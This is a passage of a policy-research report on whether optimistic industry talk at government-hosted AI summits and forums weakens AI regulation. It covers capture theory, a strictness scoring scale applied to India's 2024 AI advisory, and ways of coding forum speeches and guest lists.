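# How industry optimism at national forums shapes the strictness of AI rules

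## The claim, and what a reader needs to test it

Since 2023, the governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have also hosted many events with the companies that build it, from global summits with heads of state to private meetings of a dozen people. This report uses "government-industry forum" to mean an event that a government hosts or officially backs, where ministers and companies discuss AI policy in public or in private. Speakers at these forums often say that AI's benefits are large and near, that its risks are manageable, and that governments should keep rules light or delay them. This report calls that message "industry optimism", whether a company voices it or an official repeats it.

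The strongest form of the critics' claim is that optimistic talk at forums makes AI rules weaker than they would otherwise be. A legal duty becomes a voluntary promise, a deadline slips, or a bill never appears. This can happen without bribery. A minister spends three days hearing from the people who know the technology best that compulsory testing would drive investment abroad, and hardly anyone in the room disagrees. The minister then repeats the point to the cameras. After that, proposing a strict bill would mean publicly backing down, and civil servants know this when they draft the rules.

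The rival explanation is that forums only reflect choices governments have already made. A government would first decide to attract AI investment, then pick a theme, guest list and speakers to match.

*India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) quotes two objections to the New Delhi summit of February 2026 from Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. Gupta said the event made it normal for AI firms "to directly shape governance rules" alongside states, and also called it "political theater". These objections are hard to reconcile. If a summit is theater, rules aren't weakened there, and the place to look for industry influence is where the decisions presented at the summit were made.

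Dates can often help test the claim. If a ministry published its light-touch position (existing law, guidance and voluntary steps in place of new binding duties) months before the companies spoke at the forum, their speeches did not produce it. The companies may still have influenced the position by arguing for it in private a year earlier.

Research on American AI policy gives the critics some support. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and options officials discuss at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy came up in 13. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance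 of AI*, studied the AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which resemble forums. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and their stories about AI's past and future also served as arguments for particular forms of governance. The interviews record informed opinion and the hearings record arguments, but neither study compares a rule with what it would have been without such talk.

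### Four kinds of forum

An international summit hosted by one country gives companies the highest-level access to government. The guest list for the New Delhi summit included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis), along with the presidents of France and Brazil. Governments write the closing declaration, but companies can publish their own promises alongside it, as a group of them did at Seoul in 2024. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law obliges the companies to keep them.

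A national technology week, such as London Tech Week, resembles a trade fair. Ministers give speeches and companies hire stands. Both want good news that day, so a company can announce a data centre to coincide with a minister's speech. The company gets publicity and some goodwill, but seldom a chance to edit official text.

Closed roundtables have no public speeches, and the press sees only a photograph and perhaps a guest list. Officials may hand out questions or the outline of a proposal, and companies can comment before anyone else has read it. Of all the forum formats, this one comes closest to giving companies a part in drafting the rules, and it leaves the smallest public record.

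Newspapers, banks and business associations also run summits, but these count as government forums only if the government lends its name or money. A minister speaking at one is not enough. Investment announcements are often the main event. A minister who has just announced a large investment alongside a company has something to lose if the company pulls out, even if it never threatens to. But firms also choose sites for their electricity, land and engineers, so an investment pledge followed by a lenient rule is weak evidence that the pledge influenced the rule.

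Four governments have hosted a global AI summit so far. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. South Korea's 2024 summit in Seoul kept a similar focus. France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in 2025, turned to governance and coordination among advanced economies. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in 2026, emphasised "inclusive growth" and was the first in a developing country. The host picks the title, so the shift from safety to action to impact is not necessarily a sign of industry influence. India had its own reasons to change the subject. It wants to speak for poorer countries, whose delegates came to discuss affordable deployment, health care and education. India's binding rules on labelling and removing AI-generated content also took effect the same week as the summit, which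 would be surprising if companies had talked the government out of regulating.

### Regulatory capture

The critics suspect what is usually called capture. The theory goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an industry wants the state's power to coerce and can use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products, and fix prices.

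Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were winning freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were good. These variables explained about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Railway pressure could explain this pattern, but a sensible highway department would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The rule in Texas and Louisiana is better evidence of railway pressure. Both states capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and at double that for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the trains.

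Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, though readers have long identified the article with it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed how economists had developed the theory of capture, including models of revolving doors (officials who move to jobs in the industry), lobbying by supplying information, and pressure through threats. The review defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that oversee them. Forum talk about a future AI law fits only the broad definition,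 which is so broad that it also covers a charity's successful letter to a minister.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard, and claims about AI should meet it. They define capture as regulation being consistently turned from serving the public to serving the firms it regulates, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

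Defining the public interest is the hard part. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that statutes can stand in for it, so that capture means policy that serves industry over what the legislature intended. Many countries have no AI statute, so the next best standard is the harm the government had said it would prevent. Even that is open to dispute, because governments change their minds for good reasons and voters replace governments. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected politicians carry it out with voters' approval than when an agency quietly does it alone.

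Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers what they call corrosive capture, in which companies seek less regulation. Critics of AI forums allege this kind of capture, which Stigler's theory handles badly because his industries wanted more regulation to keep out competitors. Two opponents of new central AI rules disagree about which groups pose the greater danger. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology firms to shape any new AI statute to keep out competitors. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology firms have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades, and the greater danger comes from other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Strictness alone cannot show whose interests a rule serves, because a strict rule may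 reflect a lobby's success if Dickinson is right, while a light one may sometimes reflect a lobby's defeat if the *Framework* is right.

Cultural capture is the form of regulatory capture that best fits a summit. It works through shared outlook, status and social ties, without payment or threat. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Experiments support his point about status. In one, people took a trivia quiz and experimenters then labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. The stars received higher offers in a bargaining game over money. The experiment was far removed from government, but seating a company chief among presidents on a stage confers much more status than a trivia quiz does.

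Kwak thought that in most cases nobody could prove cultural capture was the deciding factor, because officials always have several reasons for what they believe. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded the problem and called regulatory decisions "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than they need. Carpenter and Moss nevertheless count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about. A minister who comes home from a summit sincerely persuaded has been influenced, but calling this capture requires evidence that companies planned it and that the public was harmed.

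### When a rule merely suits the industry

Suppose AI companies ask a government not to require tests before release, and the law that follows requires none. The companies' request may not be the reason. The ministry may have lacked the staff to run tests, or concluded that existing product law covered the danger. Carpenter and Moss list coincidence, mistakes and bureaucratic drift among the ways an industry can gain from a rule it did nothing to obtain, and note that a rule serving the public may also happen to suit the industry.

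In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Similarly, when a company chief tells a summit that ministers now understand the industry, the remark is evidence only of what an interested party believes.

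In the second case, American radio regulators refused in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Historians commonly attribute this to stations that wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination of the record found no sign of improper influence by broadcasters. Broadcasters had little need for it, since every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, wanted the same decision.

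Capture also comes in degrees. In Moss and Carpenter's notation, a regulation brings benefits B at cost K, and capture subtracts C. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η, a chosen threshold. Capture is weak if the regulation still meets that threshold after the loss, and strong if C exceeds B − K − η. This calculation doesn't work if industry pressure stops an AI rule from ever being written, because there is no B to subtract from. The loss is then whatever the rule would have achieved, and any estimate of that will be open to argument.

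### Who knows what the models can do

The question matters for AI safety because governments depend on companies for knowledge of the most capable models. A developer can study a new model before any official sees it, and it decides what to publish about the results. Dickinson notes that outsiders need technical fluency even to ask a meaningful question about AI. He sees this as a reason to pass fewer laws, since legislators who know so little will write bad ones. This is a serious argument, and a minister could accept it without having been captured by industry.

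In related work that Moss and Carpenter summarise, the political scientist Nolan McCarty concluded that where policy is complex, regulators who honestly pursue the public interest may still seem to favour industry because they need its information. Sometimes that is the best available outcome, better than a ban or no regulation.

For AI, though, a government's dependence on companies for information reinforces itself. Duties to test models and report the results would let a government learn things that companies have not chosen to disclose, but these duties are among the first that a light or late approach gives up. Little is lost if the optimists are right about the risks, but if they are wrong, the government has fewer ways to find out and still depends on the same people for information.

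### From speech to enforcement

The claim implies a chain of events: a statement at the forum, a change in the official agenda, a draft, a final text, and enforcement. The following sections cover the tools for examining each link, then follow the chain in India, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States.

A hypothetical case shows what evidence the chain requires. In June a company chief tells a technology week that compulsory testing would push developers abroad. The ministry's work programme listed a testing bill in the spring, but in September it lists "guidance on testing" instead. The draft released for comment in the new year makes tests voluntary and gives the same reason as the chief. Charities and academics object, but the final text keeps the tests voluntary. Every link holds, so the case deserves a serious look, though the finance ministry may have dropped the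 bill in May for its own reasons. If the spring programme had already listed "guidance", the second link would have failed, because the speech would have endorsed a decision already made.

Companies may also shape the agenda but fail to get the rules they want, when a scandal or a hostile parliament intervenes. A test that looked only at cases where companies got their way would find influence in every one.

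Enforcement needs to be assessed separately from a rule's wording. Borges's *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* distinguishes capture before a rule takes effect, when firms shape its wording, from capture afterwards, when they influence the agency to avoid complying. Firms that have shaped the wording have little left to evade, but those that lost the argument over the text can still try to influence the regulator. A strict law can also be in force for years while an understaffed agency brings no cases.

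## Measuring how strict a rule is

Anyone who argues that talk at a forum made a rule lighter has to say which part got lighter. Governments often tighten one part of a rule while loosening another, and people who disagree about whether the result is strict may be reading different clauses. Japan's AI Promotion Act, a statute fully in force since September 2025, lets the government ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but it does not allow fines on private firms. Singapore relies on voluntary official guidance, though this can explain how to run an AI system more clearly than a broadly worded statute would. Japan would rank as stricter by number of laws, but Singapore might rank as stricter in daily practice.

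*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores a rule's legal force separately from its level of detail. On its scale of 1 to 5, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 for legal force, and Singapore's framework would get a 2.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a similar split among governments that host no developer of the most capable models. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A government can publish a great deal about AI without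 binding anyone, and a company that mainly wanted to avoid binding duties could accept nearly all of it.

### The six components

The scale below splits a rule into six components and scores each one 0 if absent, 1 if partial and 2 if full. It was made for this reference, and nobody has validated it. It works best for comparing two versions of the same rule and poorly for ranking countries.

| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 |
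|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise or free-standing guidance | Official advice that leans on an existing law | Binding law or regulation |
| Coverage | None of the firms that offer the systems at issue | Some of them, by size, sector or use | All of them |
| Duties before release | None | The firm labels, documents or tests its own system | An outside test or a permission that can stop the release |
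| Deadlines | None | A date to comply | A date to comply and a date to prove it |
| Penalties | None | Only those of other laws | The rule's own |
| Enforcement body | Nobody has the job of checking | A named body without clear powers or procedures | A named body that can investigate and act |

Each component matches a way of weakening a rule: turning a duty into advice, exempting most firms, replacing a compulsory test with a label, delaying a date, removing a fine, or taking away a regulator's power to act.

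The scorer should work from the official text and record the version date and the clause behind each score. If the text cannot be found, the entry stays blank, because the missing text may still contain the duty. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise distinguish absent provisions from those they cannot score. They also want two people to score independently and calculate how far they agree before discussing their differences.

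### Published indices

The closest precedent comes from environmental policy. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, created an index of how strict such policies are. According to the original paper, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, the index simplifies a "multidimensional reality". Its scores correlated fairly well with other measures, including surveys of perceived strictness. A 2022 update with the same title covers 40 countries and 13 policy instruments from 1990 to 2020. A comparable check on AI rules would need years of enforcement records and incident data, and Prabhakar and colleagues leave it to later studies.

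Several AI indices appeared in 2026, and they measure different things. Prabhakar and colleagues use 25 criteria, including innovation, economic growth and public trust, so a high total would indicate a well-developed policy more than a strict one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring strictness. It distinguishes legal obligations in force from laws that have not taken effect or impose no duties, and it has a separate indicator for whether an authority has opened an investigation or held a regulatory meeting about a specific AI product.

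The broadest index is also the least suited to tracing policy changes. *AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026), by a software engineer in Chile, describes a website that scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. An AI model, Claude, does the research each month, and nobody audits it. A score of 5 means the level of the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so a country's score can fall while its law stays the same. The scores therefore cannot show when a country relaxed its rules.

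A rule's total score also depends on how its components are weighted. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), an index of laws against misinformation, gives 1 point for a power to order corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. Its regional findings held when every power counted equally, but individual countries' scores may shift under other weights. The six components here carry equal weight, for lack of a good argument for other weights.

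### India's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, with a general election due within months, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a short letter about AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, traces the letter to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini gave a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". After that answer, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior technology minister, accused Google of breaking the rules for online platforms and the criminal law.

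The ministry addressed the letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms". In Indian law an intermediary is anyone who stores or transmits electronic records for others, which takes in telecoms companies, search engines and online marketplaces. The ministry told them to:

- stop users from sharing unlawful content through AI tools;
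- prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process;
- obtain "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, and label the model as fallible;
- warn users what would happen to them if they spread unlawful material;
- mark AI-generated content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake (a convincing fake image or recording), so that others could trace the platform, the user and the "first originator".

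The letter ended with a reminder that breaking the Information Technology Act or its rules could lead to prosecution. The ministry wanted compliance "with immediate effect" and a status report within 15 days.

Three days later Chandrasekhar posted on X that only large platforms needed permission and startups did not. The Wire (2024) reported that the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also exempted platforms in health care and agriculture, and said the letter was not a "regulatory framework". The letter contains none of these exemptions, and Chandrasekhar's posts had no statutory effect, as the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024) pointed out in *Analysis*.

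On 15 March the ministry replaced the letter. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, a summary for company lawyers, lists two deletions, the requirements to get permission and to submit a status report. Firms still had to label unreliable models and meet the duties on unlawful content, bias, elections and deepfakes.

| Component | 1 March | 15 March | Reason |
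|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 1 | 1 | Both letters are advice that leans on binding rules |
| Coverage | 2 | 2 | Both address all intermediaries and platforms |
| Duties before release | 2 | 1 | The ministry dropped permission and kept the label |
| Deadlines | 2 | 1 | Immediate effect stayed, but the 15-day report went |
| Penalties | 1 | 1 | Both point to penalties in other laws |
| Enforcement body | 1 | 0 | The ministry no longer had permissions to grant or reports to read |
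| **Total** | **9** | **6** | |

Some of these scores are open to argument. The second letter deserves a 1 for legal force because, as Tripathy explains, a platform that ignores it could also breach the binding rules behind it, and platforms that breach those rules can become liable for what their users post. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that advisories are not binding rules in India, which might suggest a 0.

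Coverage is harder to score. Under the ministers' 4 March reading of the first letter, its coverage score drops to 1 and its total score to 8. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry initially sent the second letter to only eight large social media companies. Tripathy nevertheless advised all intermediaries to follow it, and Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, also read it as applying to intermediaries generally.

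Professional summaries get clauses wrong. IAPP wrote that the second letter expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but the first had already threatened prosecution under the Act and the criminal code. Lexplosion's list for 15 March still includes the "first originator", while MyIndMakers' *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* reports that the letter dropped the phrase and quotes a new sentence about identifying users who alter content. Lexplosion had used identical wording for the first letter in *Centre re-iterates requirement for compliance with due-diligence obligations*, so it probably didn't update its list.

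The choice of baseline matters as much as the scores. In December 2023 the ministry told platforms to follow the existing rules on deepfakes and to tell users what content those rules prohibit, but it did not ask them to do anything before releasing a model. The score for pre-release requirements therefore went from 0 to 2 and back to 1 within three months. The government's final position was less strict than on 1 March but stricter than in February.

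### Who objected, and to what

Startup founders and investors publicly criticised the letter. Pratik Desai, founder of the farming startup Kisan AI, called it "terrible and demotivating". Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a "travesty". The news site TechCrunch collected these reactions in *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*, which Kowatek reposted. Nachiappan (2024) reports in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that startups warned the order could end their ventures early and favour bigger firms that could afford to comply.

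Other critics were more worried about the government's power. Tripathy argued that the ministry was trying to license AI although nothing in the Act allowed it to. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Amber Sinha (2024) called the letter "a rushed foray into AI regulation". The Internet Governance Project thought that requiring permission would give the government control over which AI tools companies could deploy. It pointed out that Krutrim, an Indian chatbot, had also made things up but had not attracted the same attention as Gemini. IPRMENTLAW (2024), an Indian media-law site, asked whether a plain fact about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process, which the second letter left open.

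People who feared censorship and people who feared for their products both wanted the clause removed, so it is hard to credit the reversal to industry alone. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) attributes the reversal to industry concerns, but qualifies this with "presumably" and cites no document.

The ministry may also have been glad to back down. For the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. One official suggested that the letter resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. Their paper, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, describes MeitY as favouring a light touch, though other parts of the government wanted more regulation. Startups also had a sympathetic minister. On the weekend after the first letter, Vaishnaw was pressing Google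 to put Indian startups' apps back in its store.

Founders and investors attacked the clause on social media and in the press, and it was gone in two weeks. That timing fits industry pressure, but the critics' overlap and the ministry's own preferences fit it less well. None of these accounts mentions a summit, technology week or roundtable.

### Where the score misleads

The total fell by 3 points out of 12, but that doesn't show which clause mattered most. If the ministry had deleted only the permission requirement and kept the status report, the total would have fallen only from 9 to 8, though the government would have lost its only means of stopping a release. Tripling the weight of duties before release gives the two actual letters 13 and 8 out of 16, a steeper fall that still doesn't show which clause caused it.

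Very different rules can also have the same total score. A binding statute with its own fines and a capable regulator, but which requires only large firms to test their own models by a fixed date, would score 9, the same as an advisory of doubtful legality. The component scores are therefore the finding, and the total is at most a summary of them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, similarly lists the permission requirement separately in its *India* records, as adopted on 1 March and revoked on 15 March.

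The scale does not count obligations that continue after release. Tripathy called two of these, preventing bias and marking synthetic content, onerous. The second letter kept both, so industry gained less than the removal of the permission clause suggests.

Delay can weaken a rule even if the wording of its duties doesn't change. In 2026, the EU revised the schedule for several of the AI Act's high-risk duties. A change like that may not lower a rule's strictness score, because the rule still has a compliance date. The scorer has to record the date beside the score and count the months between the old and new dates as months without the duty.

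A strict rule that nobody enforces will still score well. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a carefully drafted law can earn a strong design score despite weak enforcement, and their own framework has the same problem. The enforcement component only partly corrects for this. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings, and such a body would get a 1. But a regulator with full powers and only three employees would get a 2, and detecting its weakness would require a separate record of staff, investigations and fines. Scores can also be too low. Guidance scores close to zero even if firms follow it closely because the government buys only from those that do.

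The Indian permission clause poses a harder problem because it scored 2 even though nobody could have complied with it. Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could establish a model's reliability, and the ministry had not explained how to apply. Since even the most widely used models make errors, "unreliable" might have meant all of them. Officials could have used the clause to block any new model, or ignored it. The Internet Governance Project also thought a court challenge was possible, because the rules for intermediaries do not explicitly cover AI models. The public probably lost little protection when the ministry dropped the clause. If the ministry had dropped a workable test backed by a statute, the public would have lost far more, but the score would have fallen by the same one point.

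## Recording what was said at a forum

Researchers can score a rule's strictness from its text alone, but to test whether a forum affected that text, they also need a record of what people argued there, who they were, and how often anyone argued the opposite. Without that record, each side in a dispute about a summit can quote whichever speech supports its view.

A researcher collects the forum's speeches, agendas, speaker lists and press coverage, and splits each speech into statements. The researcher then codes each statement by the argument it makes, and notes who made it, when and to what audience. A second person codes the same statements without seeing the first person's codes or, if possible, the speakers' names.

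### Getting the words right

Press reports are a poor substitute for a transcript. When US Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Adamson and Madhani (2025) led their Associated Press report with his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry. That was a fair lead, but Vance spoke for more than fifteen minutes and also attacked large companies that ask for safety rules. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has a time-stamped transcript.

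News coverage may also be biased. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which coded news stories as emphasising caution, innovation, both or neither, identifies a cautionary bias in North American coverage. Coding summit speeches from American newspaper reports could therefore make the speakers seem more worried than they were.

Tidied-up transcripts can be worse than press reports. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), posted on GitHub, is a copy of the speech with its grammar corrected by an AI model. In Roll Call's version, Vance says he likes seeing a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations. The corrected copy replaces this with a bland line about "pragmatic growth" and omits his complaint that too many AI industry leaders "miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers. A researcher coding the speech from this copy would miss its most open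 call for deregulation and one of its few criticisms of the industry.

Roll Call's transcript also has gaps, including two inaudible words. In it, Vance promises American workers a seat at the table for "all major policy decisions", while the other copy has "all major AI policy decisions". Only the recording can show which is correct.

Closed sessions leave no transcript. According to AI Now Institute's *Road To Summit Launch Essay* (2026), the global summits have consistently reserved their second day for closed-door talks between governments and industry, with very few civil-society participants. The record should include a row for each such session, with the title, date and known attendees, and leave the text blank. A blank means that outsiders don't know what the participants argued, not that nobody argued for lighter rules.

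### Counting who was there

According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), the host government has usually decided who takes part in the global summits. A guest list is therefore evidence of the government's intentions as well as the companies' access, and a lopsided list is as consistent with a government that had already made up its mind as it is with capture.

The labels on a guest list need checking. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list for Bletchley Park, has 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 companies and related bodies, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. But it counts Cohere for AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, as academia and civil society, and puts Apollo Research (a safety research group), Eleuther AI (a non-profit research group) and the philanthropic Omidyar Group among the companies. Moving those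 four raises the academia and civil society count from 46 to 48 and lowers the company count from 40 to 38.

That hardly matters here, but it could in a smaller meeting. Nationality may matter more, since UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies were based in the United States.

Summit lists differ in whether they include the host government. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including the two hosts, South Korea and Britain. The Bletchley list leaves out Britain, which hosted that summit. With Britain added, the fair comparison is 28 governments at Bletchley with 20 at Seoul.

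Leach's list of witnesses at the US Senate hearings handles awkward cases another way, by giving some people two labels. It counts Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as both academia and tech industry, and William Saunders as "formerly" tech industry. It is better to record current employer, past employer and funder in separate columns and publish the totals both ways. Even then, the number of industry speakers doesn't show how many speakers were optimists, because people from industry sometimes ask for rules and officials sometimes argue against them.

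Being invited to a forum also doesn't guarantee a chance to speak. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, counted the speakers on the centre stage of a 2025 summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Of 82 speakers, 37 came from industry, 5 from academia and 3 from civil society. Birhane, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, was in dispute with the organisers, who had made her cut slides about Gaza shortly before her keynote. But she took the affiliations from the event's website, so anyone can repeat the count.

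Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* later reported that almost half of that summit's speakers came from "tech companies", without mentioning that the figure covered only the centre stage. The mix of speakers on the other stages may have been quite different.

Campaigners have made similar complaints about the summits in Paris and New Delhi. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote that industry representatives "notably outnumber" civil society leaders among the Paris speakers. That claim needs a count and a list of names before it goes into the record. The group's other complaint, that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability, is easier to check against the agenda.

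*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) breaks down the 793 public events in New Delhi by organiser. About 40% involved government bodies, and companies and trade associations ran another 35%. Gupta also did a rough keyword analysis, in which words such as "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout the agenda, while "accountability" and "discrimination" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. This comparison is uneven because the list of plenary titles is shorter than the full agenda, so any given word is much less likely to appear in it.

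### A list of narratives

A narrative is a recurring argument used to justify a policy. The most useful list for AI comes from a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. From those notes and the literature on capture, the team drew up a taxonomy of 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories:

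- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who take industry jobs or own shares in firms they oversee;
- market influence, such as a dominant firm setting standards;
- elusion of law, which covers ignoring or misreading existing laws;
- epistemic and discourse influence, meaning the shaping of research and public debate.

The last category includes "government adopting industry framing", the mechanism closest to what critics allege about forums. The team defined it as officials repeating, or considering only, the positions industry favours while ignoring or diminishing other approaches.

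The team applied the taxonomy to 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that the experts had collected. For the other 75, it searched Google News for AI policy stories about the US, the EU and the UK in three periods: October 2023 to February 2024 (the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act), April to June 2024 (Seoul) and January to March 2025 (Paris). From the 24,629 results, the team kept only articles from Reuters, which had come first in a reliability ranking of news sites, and filtered them by words in the title, leaving 683. It then read the titles, kept 181, and sampled 26, 16 and 33 articles from the three periods.

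Two team members coded each article. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each around the Bletchley and Seoul summits and about three around the Paris summit.

Coders also wrote down any argument that appeared to justify the behaviour. They found such arguments in 49 articles, and the team sorted them into eleven narratives. The table lists four of the most common narratives and the share of articles containing each.

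| Narrative | What the speaker argues | All 100 | Experts' 25 | Reuters 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | Rules and progress are at odds | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | Rules are excessive, obsolete or needless | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | Productivity should come before oversight | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | Laws are unclear or differ between places | 7% | 12% | 5% |

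"National interest", the argument that a country will fall behind in an AI race, ranked third, just ahead of competitiveness. The other six were rarer:

- regulators should wait until the technology matures;
- rules threaten freedoms;
- lawmakers don't understand the technology;
- society needs AI too much to let the law hinder it;
- AI will cure government inefficiency;
- industry can regulate itself.

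Competitiveness appeared in 12 articles, and in eight of them coders also marked a government as adopting industry's framing. They did the same in five articles each for "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape". If officials do pick up industry's language, they seem most likely to do so on competitiveness. But eight articles is a small number, and finance ministries worried about competitiveness long before there was an AI industry, so the concern may not have come from industry.

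### What the 249 instances are worth

The list of narratives is useful, but the totals are much weaker evidence, mainly because of how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appears in ten of the experts' 25 articles (40%) and two of the 75 Reuters articles (3%). The experts deliberately collected stories about regulation and capture, so their figure is too high for AI news generally. The Reuters figure may understate actual lobbying, because most lobbying never makes the news. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is, and neither does their average. The Reuters column is the better one to cite for the narratives, and even the most common one there appears in only about one article in eight.

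In their web summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as published around the four events, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* repeats this, but the paper describes only 75 of them that way.

The 75 stories are policy news from the months around forums, not accounts of the forums themselves. Their titles had to contain at least one word from a list that included "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "summit". This filter lets in stories about lawsuits, which may help explain why elusion of law was the most common category after discourse.

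The rise from two mechanisms to three around Paris is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, so the last period covers the first weeks of a new American government with its own views on regulation. The study also has no comparison period of a few months without a summit or a big negotiation, so it can't show that summits increase this behaviour or this talk.

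The bigger problem is how broadly capture is defined. Birhane and colleagues define lobbying as communication to an official with the goal of influencing decisions or creating a favourable position. That includes ordinary advocacy, and the taxonomy doesn't record whether the official agreed. A company could campaign against a bill, lose, and still be counted among the 249 instances. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition requires policy to have shifted, so under it most of these instances would at best be attempts at capture.

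The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing that their results do not address correlations or causal effects between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. They also conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in news stories can't support that conclusion.

### Two coders

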